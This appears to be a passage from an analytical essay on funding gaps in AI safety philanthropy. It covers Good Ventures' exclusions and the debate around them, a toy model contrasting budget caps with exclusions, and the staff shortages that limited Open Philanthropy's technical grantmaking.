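| Macrostrategy and futurism (research on humanity's long-run prospects) | The update of October 2025, from Open Philanthropy | Earlier limits confirmed by staff, but only by implication | Considered case by case |
| Community building among high-school students | The head of Leaf; Todd | Reported only by grantees and outsiders | Not mentioned in the update |
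| Political campaigns | Todd | Legal limit on foundations, not an exclusion | No change |
| Most agent foundations research (mathematical theory of how ideal agents would reason) | Todd | Reported as falling below the funding bar, not as an exclusion | Not mentioned in the update |

Digital minds research is the only excluded area named in a public announcement. There is nearly as good evidence for the exclusion of the rationalist community, the network around LessWrong whose members try to reason more accurately and often work on AI risk. Moskovitz wrote that he did not want "to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance. It is unclear from his wording which organisations belong to that community.

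The evidence about right-leaning groups supports a narrower claim than the one Habryka made. One commenter on the forum replied to his claim with only "This is false", which doesn't settle the question. Another commenter's counterexample, a Norwegian think tank, has little to do with American party politics. Muehlhauser's account is more useful because he concedes that there was a limit but denies that it was total. The phrase "a wider range" in the 2025 update fits his account, since it suggests that Good Ventures had already been considering some work of this kind.

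This evidence doesn't show a formal exclusion of political advocacy. Todd also mentions think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear under American influence, so in those cases the grantee may be the one avoiding the donor. The head of Leaf attributed the rule on high-school students to Open Philanthropy, not to Good Ventures. A rule that Open Philanthropy's staff made would presumably also apply to money from other donors who take their advice, so it would matter more to those donors.

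Case-by-case review is close to what Moskovitz had given up in 2024. It may be manageable now because it covers only a few areas, but it still takes the donors' time, and applicants cannot know the answer in advance. Berger did not consider the October changes a huge update, since Open Philanthropy was already sending such work to other donors. Those donors' share of the money Open Philanthropy directed was also growing, so by 2026 applicants refused by Good Ventures had a better chance of finding funding elsewhere than in 2024.

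### The donor's reasons

The official reason, limited time and attention, puzzled some readers. One asked why research on digital minds should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety did, and suspected that the reason was a euphemism for not believing in the work. Moskovitz answered that attention and belief are connected, because every area he funds takes some of his energy, and he finds it harder to spend that energy where he lacks conviction. His political giving made him anxious about retaliation, but he was convinced it was worth it. He had thought for a long time about funding work on insects instead of chickens or pigs and remained unconvinced. Such areas were each small, but their number was growing.

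Moskovitz also worried about harm to other grantees. He thought research on digital minds encourages people to believe that AI safety is about machines becoming conscious and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films. Most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe have nothing to do with consciousness. If the public or politicians misunderstood this, everyone else working on AI safety would have a harder time. He did not think the research was bad overall and hoped that another donor would pay for it.

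Reputation was one reason for the exclusions. Habryka had guessed that the donors were concerned about their public reputation, or about work so odd that it might harm them in other ways. Moskovitz called this basically right, but he came to regret his wording and withdrew the comment after readers reduced everything he wrote to public relations. Commenters on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* had the same argument a year later. One thought that talk of reputation left out the strain on Moskovitz of answering for things he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the general picture.

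Moskovitz spoke most personally about his unwillingness to answer for work he did not endorse. He was tired of finding that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. He mostly blamed the rationalist norm of *decoupling*, judging a person's claim about one subject separately from their offensive views on another. He thought this norm brought people with fringe views into the community as long as they were right about something unusual.

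Readers suggested that Moskovitz could distance himself from such grants by endowing an independent organisation to make them. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him, correctly in his view, that critics would still hold him responsible. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a San Francisco group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. Many people there blamed the couple for backing Boudin, although Moskovitz had not voted for him, and a public clarification helped only slightly.

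### Weak work, strategy and reputation

A funder may turn down a kind of work because it thinks the work is weak, because its money or attention would do more elsewhere, or because it does not want to be associated with the work. These reasons have different remedies. Better results should win over a funder that thinks the work is weak. A funder short of attention could rely on a trusted adviser to check the work. Giving anonymously would avoid most of the damage to a donor's reputation, but it would not help a donor who feels responsible for whatever the money supports.

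Agent foundations is the clearest case of a judgement about quality. If Todd is right that Open Philanthropy found most of this research below its bar, the researchers may have good reason to disagree, but any applicant risks being turned down on those grounds. The 2024 exits were different, at least by the donors' account. Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought all the areas were valuable in expectation, and he wanted others to fund them.

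The distinction is less clear for the rationalist community. Moskovitz disliked how it treats fringe opinions, which is partly an objection to being associated with it and partly a view about whether its institutions are good for the world. Habryka also recalled that, more than a year before the announcement, Open Philanthropy had declined to fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong, so at least that refusal came before the exclusion and may have had other grounds.

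Even a donor who cares only about doing the most good might exclude good work to protect their reputation. Suppose a subarea costs $3 million a year and does as much good per dollar as the other $572 million that Good Ventures gives. Dropping it makes sense if being associated with it makes the other grants more than about 0.5% less effective. If the subarea does three times as much good per dollar, the threshold is about 1.6%. Effects that small are nearly impossible to measure, and in a large portfolio they can outweigh the good done by almost any small programme. The argument is therefore hard to refute, and a donor can use it to justify dropping nearly anything small and strange.

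The press coverage is weak evidence against it. One forum commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's hostile articles had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy and AI risk, and Good Ventures was continuing to fund work on AI risk. Moskovitz accepted that plenty of criticism would continue but thought that less was still better. Small subareas rarely make the news before someone decides to attack them, though, so a lack of past coverage is little evidence of how they would fare.

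Handing the work to other donors may not protect the field, because if digital minds research makes AI safety look silly, it will do so whoever pays. A commenter added that other funders might care less about the movement's image, and that journalists were still describing Lighthaven, Lightcone's conference venue, as an effective altruism venue. Moskovitz replied that spreading work across funders reduces some of the risks some of the time, and that more funders could share the effort of explaining and defending it. His reply is a stronger case for handing off work to protect one donor's time and conscience than for doing so to protect the field.

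### Habryka's case against exclusions

Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures said it was leaving some areas when it had really drawn up a blacklist. If a donor leaves an area, an organisation that works in several can still get money for its other work. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, but could not get a grant for it. Habryka thought Good Ventures was excluding people who shared its goal because of their methods, associations or conclusions. Moskovitz at first took this as an accusation of lying, then accepted that the categories had been broad.

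Habryka argued that AI risk is too poorly understood for a donor to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. People who study digital minds often do so because of what they expect AI to be like, and their answers could affect practical choices about how to control it. He wanted funders to judge people by their track record and the accuracy of their predictions, and to let them choose their own methods. On this view, an exclusion does more damage than the loss of the grants alone, because the lost research might have changed how funders spend the rest of their money.

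He also thought the unusual work had attracted some of the field's best people and several of its other donors, including McCaleb, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Moskovitz believed nearly the opposite, that the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders as it grew stranger. Both could be right about different donors. These three are evidence that unusual work attracts some donors, but we can't tell from them how many others stayed away. Moskovitz admitted that he had no good way to settle the question.

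Other replies defended the donor's right to choose. One commenter had first felt that something was going wrong but, after reading Moskovitz's explanations, came to think it healthier for projects to have donors who wholeheartedly believe in them, although some good projects might suffer in the meantime. Moskovitz similarly advised the rationalist community to find funders who shared its norms. Habryka answered that a funder doesn't have to belong to a community to support its useful work, and that if Moskovitz was right about the community's faults, they would show up as poor results. That is a fair reply to a donor who cares only about results, but it would not persuade Moskovitz, who had said that he refuses to pay for certain things even when they do good on balance.

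### Caution beyond the written rule

Habryka also expected people to avoid far more than Good Ventures had excluded. A grantee that depends on one donor has good reason to be careful. For example, a group might get $800,000 of its $1 million budget from Good Ventures and be considering a project worth $50,000 to its mission, but close to an unpublished limit on what Good Ventures will fund. If the group sees a 10% chance of losing the grant over the project, the expected loss is $80,000, so it will drop the idea, even though Good Ventures might not have objected.

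A published list of exclusions would remove much of this uncertainty, but Moskovitz preferred to explain less because he found that every detail he offered gave people something new to attack. This spared him arguments about where to draw each line. It also left grantees to guess what was excluded, and a cautious grantee will assume that more is excluded than actually is.

It is uncertain how much self-censorship followed. Habryka has said that several organisations, which he did not name, received strong hints that they could lose all their funding if they entered an excluded area. When Habryka described the effect on people he knew, Moskovitz accepted that his own decisions were having a chilling effect and promised to try to reduce it. But Moskovitz was relying on Habryka's reading and had no independent knowledge. Self-censorship is also hard to observe from outside, because there is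 no rejected application when nobody proposes a project.

Muehlhauser offered some evidence on the other side. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He later posted examples of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies in public, and corrected the list after two of the people on it turned out not to have Open Philanthropy funding. These examples are limited evidence because criticising an AI company is different from criticising the donor, as Habryka noted in reply. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was willing to work with its own critics, but guessed that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz would hurt a group's chances of funding.

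The same caution could affect staff's advice to other donors. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would judge grants less accurately wherever Good Ventures had strong views about reputation, because staff who keep disagreeing with their main funder eventually fall out with it. He therefore advised any new donor with more than about $200 million to set up a separate organisation, perhaps with some of Open Philanthropy's staff. Moskovitz replied that Open Philanthropy already worked with other donors and that, as far as he knew, he did not get in their way. But Muehlhauser reported that in the year before his post his team had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had just dropped.

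## What each explanation predicts

A group that loses its funding can't tell from the rejection whether the funder has reached a limit on AI safety spending or has stopped supporting that kind of work. Development economists have a similar problem when they ask why a country invests so little. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, lists ten plausible causes, from corruption to low saving, and uses interest rates to narrow them down. Interest rates are high when savers supply too little capital, because investors compete for it, and low when investment is held back by a lack of profitable projects.

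In philanthropy, the marginal value of a dollar reflects how scarce funding is, much as the interest rate does in lending. A binding cap on AI safety's share of the budget raises the value of the next dollar throughout the field, whereas an exclusion raises it only in the excluded work. A small model can express this difference precisely.

### A model with three subareas

Suppose AI safety consists of research, training and advocacy, which receive x, y and z million dollars a year from all donors together. The good they do is

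V = 5 ln x + 3 ln y + 2 ln z

The labels and weights are made up. With the natural logarithm, ln, each doubling of a subarea's money adds the same amount of good, so each further million adds less than the one before. At the margin, a million dollars adds 5/x units of good in research, 3/y in training and 2/z in advocacy.

The logarithm is also Coefficient's rule of thumb for returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly logarithmically. If a problem might need anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion, each doubling of spending has a broadly similar chance of being the one that solves it. Cotton-Barratt extends the question to whole fields, including lobbying for a range of related policies.

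The funder has $48 million for AI safety. Other donors always give $2 million to advocacy and nothing to the rest, so the field has $50 million. As long as a dollar does more good in one subarea than in another, the funder should move it there. It stops when all three marginal values equal some number m:

5/x = 3/y = 2/z = m

Then x = 5/m, y = 3/m and z = 2/m. These add up to 10/m, which must equal 50, so m is 0.20. Research gets 25, training gets 15 and advocacy gets 10. The funder pays 8 of the 10 for advocacy.

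If the funder's AI safety budget is capped at 28, the field has 30 in total, so m = 10/30, or 0.33, and research, training and advocacy get 15, 9 and 6. If the budget is 48 but the funder excludes advocacy, advocacy gets only the 2 from other donors. Research and training split the 48 in the ratio 5 to 3, getting 30 and 18. Their marginal value is 8/48, or 0.17, while advocacy's is 2/2, or 1. With both the cap and the exclusion, research and training split 28, and their marginal value is 8/28, or 0.29.

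| Case | Research | Training | Advocacy | Marginal value (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 48, no exclusion | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Cap of 28 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Budget 48, advocacy excluded | 30 | 18 | 2 | 0.17, 0.17, 1 |
| Cap of 28, advocacy excluded | 17.5 | 10.5 | 2 | 0.29, 0.29, 1 |

The cap reduces every subarea's total by 40%. But the funder's own grants to advocacy fall by half, from 8 to 4, because the outside donors' 2 doesn't change. Someone reading only the funder's grant list might conclude that it had turned against advocacy. With a cap of 8 or less, the funder would give advocacy nothing even if it didn't exclude it, because research and training would be at least as good a use of its last dollar. A lack of grants to a subarea is weak evidence of an exclusion unless a dollar there would do more good than the dollars the funder is spending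 elsewhere.

The size of the funding gap again depends on the bar. With the cap alone, the field has no gap at the funder's bar of 0.33, but at a bar of 0.20 it could use another 20. With the exclusion alone, advocacy could use another 10 before its marginal value fell to the funder's bar of 0.17. Lifting the exclusion would give advocacy only 8, because the funder would take that money from research and training, which would raise its bar to 0.20.

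A budget of 28 is a binding cap only if the funder's other causes do less than 0.33 units of good per million at the margin. If they also do 0.33, the funder has no reason to move money into AI safety, and the allocation looks exactly the same. We can't tell from the model which is the case, and Coefficient's view that some worldviews have no common unit makes it hard for anyone to tell.

### When both limits apply

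Suppose both limits are in force and advocacy receives 2. Lifting only the cap gives the funder another 20, but all of it goes to research and training, so advocacy gains nothing. Lifting only the exclusion raises advocacy to 6, with the extra 4 coming from research (2.5) and training (1.5). Lifting both raises advocacy to 10, a gain of 8.

How much of that shortfall of 8 is attributed to the cap depends on which restriction the funder lifts first. If it lifts the cap first, that step adds nothing and lifting the exclusion then adds 8, so the exclusion seems to account for the whole shortfall. If it lifts the exclusion first, each step adds 4, so the two seem equally responsible. Neither order is more correct, because the cap affects advocacy only once the funder is willing to support it.

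In such cases, economists conventionally average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be removed. Shorrocks (2013) developed this method for the study of inequality in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, and *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply it. Here the cap gets (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and the exclusion gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6. No other method meets all four conditions set out in the 2025 paper, which include that the parts add up to the whole and that a cause which never makes a difference gets zero. The method is a reasonable way to divide blame but a poor guide to what to change, since lifting the cap alone would give advocacy 0 rather than 2.

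*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, describes a more useful standard for deciding what to change: the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would help most, which an analyst can judge only by comparing it with the other constraints. For advocacy, that is plainly the exclusion, but for the field as a whole it is the cap. With both limits in force, lifting the cap raises V by about 4.3, while lifting the exclusion raises it by about 1.0. An exclusion can thus leave the most conspicuous gap in a field even when a cap does more damage overall.

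Lifting the cap takes $20 million from other causes, so the gain is about 0.22 per million and is worthwhile only if that money was doing less good in those causes. Lifting the exclusion takes no money from them, but it has drawbacks for the donor's attention, reputation and conscience, which the model doesn't include.

### If the saved money leaves AI safety

So far the funder has spent the money it withheld from advocacy on other AI safety work, but it could instead move that money to another cause or keep it. With a budget of 48, advocacy would still have 2, but research and training would stay at 25 and 15, each with a marginal value of 0.20. The field would have 42 instead of 50, and V would fall by about 3.2 instead of 1.8. If the funder also capped AI safety at 28, research, training and advocacy would have 15, 9 and 2, and the funder would spend only 24 of the 28 it allowed for AI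 safety.

Advocacy groups lose the same amount whether or not the money stays in AI safety. If it stays, research and training grantees gain from the exclusion and would lose if the funder lifted it. If it leaves, the exclusion doesn't affect them, but the AI safety total drops. An outsider could mistake that drop for a tighter cap, although the funder never decided to spend less on the cause.

If AI safety followed the rule that Berger described for the farm animal budget, money freed by an exclusion would stay in AI safety, as in the first version of the model, but the boost to the remaining grantees would be hard to detect. An exclusion that frees a tenth of a budget lowers the bar for everything else by a tenth, and Good Ventures said its exits amounted to less than 10% of any one area. Estimates of cost-effectiveness are far too imprecise to detect a change that small. If the funder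 had never supported the excluded work, the exclusion would free no money to trace.

### Other causes that leave the same pattern

A shortage of grantmaking staff can leave subareas with exactly the same funding as a cap would. If the budget is 48 but staff have time to place only 28 of it, and they choose well, the subareas get 15, 9 and 6. Unlike with a cap, 20 goes unspent and a bigger budget wouldn't change what the subareas get.

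The shortage of staff time can also be confined to one team. Suppose the funder's research specialists can place only 15, while their colleagues can spend freely. Training then gets 21 and advocacy gets 14, including the outside donors' 2. The marginal value is 0.14 in both, against 0.33 in research. Research looks like the excluded subarea, although the funder likes it best and would spend more on it. Todd also expected a large, overstretched funder to miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, grants to individuals and anything urgent. A gap that depends on a grant's size or urgency, whatever its subject, suggests a shortage of staff time.

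Legal limits look like exclusions because foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, however large their budgets grow. But the law restricts types of donor and activity, not viewpoints. An individual can still pay for the campaign, and a foundation can still pay the same people for work the law allows. The law is not the whole explanation if a funder also refuses that permitted work, or if its donors won't support the campaign personally.

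Judgements of quality are the hardest to distinguish from exclusions. Suppose the funder thinks the weight on advocacy should be 1/3 instead of 2. By its own estimate, advocacy's marginal value is then (1/3)/2, or 0.17, which is no better than research or training. It therefore gives advocacy nothing, and the totals are 30, 18 and 2, exactly as under the exclusion. Grant totals for that year can't show whether the funder excluded advocacy or rated it low. The two explanations predict different grants only when circumstances change. With a budget of 98, a funder that rated advocacy low would start giving to it and raise its total to 4, while a funder that excluded it would leave the total at 2. An outstanding advocacy proposal could also win a grant from a funder that rated the subarea low, but not from one that excluded it.

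A funder can judge which research areas are promising before anyone applies. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy listed areas that it had chosen with technical advisers because the areas seemed to offer high leverage. A subject missing from such a list was probably left out because it seemed less promising, not because a donor refused to fund it. By the donor's own account, the Good Ventures exits of 2024 were refusals.

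Even if the funder excludes nobody, grantees can cause a similar pattern by limiting how much they take from one source. If advocacy groups in the model refuse to take more than half their money from the funder, they get $2 million from it and $2 million from other donors, and their marginal value is 0.50 per million. The funder's remaining $46 million goes to research and training, where the marginal value is 0.17. A small gift to the advocacy groups from a new donor then brings in an equal one from the funder. Per million, the new donor's gift does 2 × 0.50 = 1 unit of good, minus the 0.17 that the funder's matching money would have done elsewhere. The net gain of 0.83 is nearly five times what the funder's own marginal million does.

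### Four tests

Rodrik's rule is that if an explanation is correct, certain signals must be present. The table applies this rule to the model's two limits and to the main rival explanations.

| Explanation | Where the next dollar does unusually much good | If the budget grows | When the gap opens | Similar groups outside the affected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding cap | Throughout AI safety | Gap shrinks everywhere | Money gets scarcer or good proposals multiply | Also short of money |
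| Exclusion | In the excluded work | Gap stays | After a decision, as grants run out | Get funded |
| Staff shortage | Wherever staff are missing | Gap stays and money sits unspent | Proposals outgrow the team | Wait too, unless another team handles them |
| Legal limit | In the restricted activity | Gap stays | No recent date, unless the law changes | Get funded for permitted work |
| Low opinion of the work | In the rejected work, if the funder is wrong | Gap may shrink as the bar falls | The funder reassesses the work | Get funded if the funder rates them higher |

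#### Is the gap general or confined to some subareas?

Answering this requires someone to score supported and unsupported work on the same scale. The closest thing to such a comparison is Todd's estimate that the bar is 1.5 to 3 times higher for groups that Good Ventures would not fund, or not fund fully. The model's exclusion produces a ratio of 6, but it is harsher than reality, because advocacy in the model can reach only 4% of the field's money, whereas Todd guessed that many of these groups could reach about 25%. His estimate also covers groups affected by law, hiring trouble or judgements of quality, so a gap confined to these groups is not yet evidence of an exclusion.

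The dollar shortfall implied by his ratio depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, a subarea with a bar three times as high has a third of the money it would need to bring its marginal value down to everyone else's, and one with a bar 1.5 times as high has two thirds. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy used a flatter curve for GiveWell's grants in 2021, on which marginal value is inversely proportional to money raised to the power 0.375. On that curve, the subarea would have only about 5% of the money it needed at the first ratio and 34% at the second. Under either curve, a cap shrinks the subareas in equal proportion, so the test doesn't depend on which curve is right.

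*Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) contrasts such curves with a simpler approach based on funding gaps. If a project needs a fixed sum and can use no more, a cap can end all funding for one subarea without affecting another. Suppose advocacy consisted of a few projects that each did 0.25 units of good per million. The funder would support them all at a bar of 0.20 and none of them at 0.33. The gap would be confined to advocacy, but the unfunded projects would be worse than the funded ones, whereas under an exclusion they would be better.

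A cap alone can't produce the multiple of 2 to 5 that Coefficient Giving quotes to other donors. In the capped model, a new donor's money achieves 0.33 per million dollars wherever it goes, and so does the funder's, so the multiple is 1. Coefficient gives four reasons for its figure, and one is that AI safety as a whole is underfunded. It estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. But if the whole field is underfunded, the best use of a new donor's dollar and the best use of Good Ventures' next dollar improve together, and the ratio between them doesn't change. The multiple has to come from the other three reasons: work outside Good Ventures' scope, the need for varied donors, and bets that Coefficient missed.

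#### Does it shrink when the budget grows?

In the model, raising a cap from 28 to 48 increases advocacy funding from 6 to 10. If the funder excludes advocacy, its funding stays at 2, and its marginal value rises from 3.5 to 6 times that of research because research now has more money. An exclusion therefore looks worse as a funder gets richer.

The clearest test would be a jump in the value of the donor's investments, which would increase the budget without changing anyone's opinion of a subarea. In practice, funders often spend more because better proposals have arrived or because they have changed their minds about the cause. Those increases are harder to interpret, since either reason could create new funding gaps while the extra money closes old ones.

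A funder can also run this test without spending more, by asking its evaluators what they would do with a larger budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave over $19 million in the round that Todd describes, against an initial target of $5–15 million, and then published a list of the groups that would have received more if it had given another $5 million or $10 million. Todd warned that the evaluators had put less thought into that list. If Good Ventures published a similar list, and excluded groups were missing from it even at twice the budget while independent evaluators ranked them near the top, a cap could hardly explain their shortfall.

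#### Did it open on the date of a decision?

Rodrik writes that "A constant cannot explain a change". A budget share that a funder set years ago can't by itself explain why one kind of grantee lost its funding in a particular summer. It can explain the loss together with something that did change, such as a fall in the donor's wealth or a large increase in applicants, but such a change should affect other kinds of grantee too.

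The relevant date is when the funder refused, because grants often last years and a group's income may hold up long after the funder has decided not to renew. Staff may also have stopped proposing a kind of work before the donor announced anything. Excluding a subarea the funder had never supported, such as research on digital minds, leaves no visible break in funding.

Timing can also produce false positives, such as the handover described in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group*. The partial reopening of October 2025 provides another test. If an exclusion caused a gap, the gap should begin to close once the donor relaxes the exclusion, even if the budget stays the same. A slow response would be hard to interpret, because staff first have to find and investigate the grants.

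#### Do similar groups outside the exclusion get funded?

If two groups have comparable staff, budgets and results, but only one falls under the supposed exclusion, a cap should limit funding for both, while an exclusion should limit it only for that one. Comparing projects within a single organisation is even better, because they share the same managers and track record, but this works only if the donor excludes kinds of work. If the donor objects to the organisation or its community, as Habryka believed had happened to Lightcone, every project loses funding, so there are no funded projects to compare with the unfunded ones.

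Without a published list, the main difficulty is knowing which groups the exclusion covers. If an outsider infers from a refusal that a group was excluded, and then uses the exclusion to explain the refusal, the argument is circular. Groups that expect a refusal may never apply, which leaves some of the most relevant cases out of the comparison.

An omission from a funder's statement can be evidence of an exclusion, but it is easy to read too much into one. Muehlhauser described in lukeprog's quick takes what Open Philanthropy would fund. A reader noticed that the passage on right-of-centre policy work didn't mention Good Ventures and wondered whether the donor had ruled out such work, a suspicion that was partly right.

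Recommendations from Open Philanthropy's own staff would be better evidence. In the discussion of the Good Ventures announcement, a commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would describe the grants it would have recommended if the policy had not changed. Such a list would show work that staff had found time to consider and had judged good enough to recommend, which would rule out two of the main rival explanations, lack of staff time and low quality.

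## Shortfalls in technical research, which the largest funder supports

Good Ventures has funded technical AI safety research for about a decade, and none of its known exclusions covers the whole field. Even so, Open Philanthropy concluded in 2025 that it had been spending too little on this research. An exclusion can't explain a general shortage of money for work the donor wants to support. The shortage could still come from a cap on AI safety spending, too few staff to assess grants, a low opinion of the research, or a lack of projects worth funding.

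### Slow growth before 2025

When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety, the field was so small that there was little research to pay for. Coefficient Giving said in March 2026 that a lack of talent and strategic clarity had held it back at first. Most of its early grants went to training programmes and new research centres.

In the years up to 2021, a lack of strong projects seems to have limited technical grants more than a lack of staff time did. Ajeya Cotra, who took over the technical grants in late 2022, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical research in 2022 and a similar sum in 2023 by October. These totals were considerably larger than those of the several years before, when more people worked on technical grants. Team size was therefore probably not what kept the earlier totals low.

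In 2021 all three full-time members of the team left. Karnofsky handled the larger grants for a while, and a colleague handled the smaller ones alongside other work. Cotra then spent her first months almost entirely on groups that had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. Money was also scarcer that winter, when Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments and raised its funding bar, so a budget cap may explain part of the shortfall. But by October 2023 Cotra thought that technical giving was far below where it should settle and that more staff could readily double it.

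It roughly doubled in 2024, to $46 million. But Berger reported that about $25 million of that went to benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI agents can do. That left little more than $20 million for all other technical research, less than Cotra's estimate for the whole field in 2022.

Berger judged this growth too slow, and blamed trouble with hiring and disappointing results from past grants. Open Philanthropy had failed to find an experienced outsider to lead the technical team, and Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over in late 2024. Berger also thought staff had been slow to see that better AI models were making the research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models.

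The two reasons are probably connected, since an organisation that expects little from a field has less reason to recruit hard for it. The slow growth of 2023 and 2024 therefore looks like the result of a staff shortage, made worse by a low opinion of the work. In January 2025, Todd wrote that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits such as FAR.AI, and he also attributed this partly to trouble with hiring. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient and several other funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

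### The 2025 request for proposals

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for roughly $40 million in technical grants over five months, nearly as much as it had given in all of 2024. It had substantially more available if the applications were good enough, and it described the invitation as partly an experiment to measure demand.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* covered 21 research areas, from finding inputs that make AI agents misbehave to the theory of why trained models generalise well or badly. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those invited to continue sent a full proposal and could expect a decision about two months later. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for anything from computing time to a new research institute.

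The request helped raise technical giving by $111 million in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants. That increase was about 60% of the growth in Coefficient Giving's wider AI safety total that year, assuming the wider total includes all the technical grants. Coefficient doesn't report the number of applicants or the sum awarded through the request alone, so outsiders can't work out the success rate.

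These figures are hard to reconcile with a binding cap. Open Philanthropy offered to spend more than the announced sum before it saw any applications. Its spending on technical research then more than tripled, while the rest of its AI safety budget also grew.

But an applicant who missed the main round's April deadline could easily have believed that the money had run out. Open Philanthropy warned that it would hold later applicants to a higher standard, which would keep rising into August and September as its staff moved to other projects. A proposal good enough for a grant in May might therefore have failed in September, even with plenty of money left.

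*Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) offers some evidence on whether good work had been going unfunded. Jake Mendel, who joined the technical team in late 2024, reported that the team had tripled its headcount and roughly tripled its grants in a year, while the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic and the set of opportunities were fixed, tripling the spending should have cut the value of the next dollar to a third, and the new grants should have been visibly worse than the old ones.

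They apparently weren't, which suggests that the smaller team had been missing good opportunities. But the opportunities were probably improving too, if Berger was right that progress in AI was making the research more useful. Mendel was also judging his own team's grants in a post meant to attract recruits.

### How staff time limits spending

A funder's staff can limit its spending as firmly as its budget can. Suppose a team has N grantmakers, each with H hours a year for assessing grants. If an assessment takes t hours and the average grant is g dollars, the most the team can give in a year is

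M = N × H × g / t

This formula doesn't include the budget. In late 2025, three people on the technical team were investigating grants. The year's total comes to about $52 million and at least 67 grants per investigator. Mendel spent most of his time finding and improving proposals, not judging them. If his colleagues did the same and each worked 1,800 hours that year, they had at most 13 hours to assess each grant. This estimate is rough because it leaves out help from other staff and the team was smaller for part of the year.

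Coefficient Giving's recruitment posts give similar figures for how much grant money one person can direct. In spring 2026 it put the average across its catastrophic-risk teams at more than $10 million per person a year, with many people directing over $50 million in their first year. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Coefficient has a reason to make the job sound important when recruiting, but the technical team's results in 2025 are in the same range.

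As in the model with three subareas, a team at this limit looks to outsiders like a team with a capped budget. Any money it can't place stays in Good Ventures' investments, where applicants can't see it.

Even if staff and grants grow together, that doesn't settle the matter, because a funder that raises a cap will also hire people to spend the extra money. Unfilled jobs are better evidence, because a funder that had reached its budget limit would have little reason to keep searching for people to give away more. Mendel was the only candidate left when he received his offer. Muehlhauser reported that hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer recruits than planned, and that Coefficient had extended a deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

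Mendel thought the jobs were hard to fill because they suited people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom preferred to do research. Those who know the field best are usually settled in other work. AI companies compete for the same candidates and can pay some of them millions of dollars a year. The technical team was willing to lower its hiring standard slightly but feared that lowering it much further would do lasting harm, though Mendel admitted that this might be a mistake. Junior recruits are easier to find, but they need experienced managers, who are also scarce.

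A shortage of staff also changes which proposals win. Consider two examples:

| | Small project | Expansion of a large group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.2M | $10M |
| Good per million dollars | 10 | 4 |
| Good per million if the money is saved for later | 3 | 3 |
| Net gain from the grant | 1.4 | 10 |
| Hours to investigate | 20 | 80 |
| Net gain per hour | 0.07 | 0.125 |

The small project does two and a half times as much good per dollar, but a grantmaker who is short of time rather than money should investigate the large one first. Small projects can therefore go unfunded even when they are well above the funding bar.

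Coefficient's grants in 2026 followed this logic. According to Coefficient Giving, most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that it had ever made by September were from that year. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which was more than the technical team gave in all of 2025. Coefficient also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Its shorter investigations allowed it to approve one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. That grant went to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

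Coefficient could also pay other people to choose grants. Berger was sceptical, because moving a grantmaker from Coefficient's payroll to a grantee's doesn't obviously save anyone's time. FAR.AI's experience supports him. It received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make its own grants but, as it explains in *Grantmaking*, it considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. But a commenter on Mendel's post had sent Coefficient a list of about ten suitable people, many of whom would be interested in choosing grants but didn't want to leave their current work. Coefficient has also taken on trainees. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a placement in which fellows help lead investigations as junior grantmakers.

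The shortage therefore results partly from Coefficient's standards for whom to trust with its money. This policy leaves good work unfunded, but it is unrelated to how much of the budget AI safety should get.

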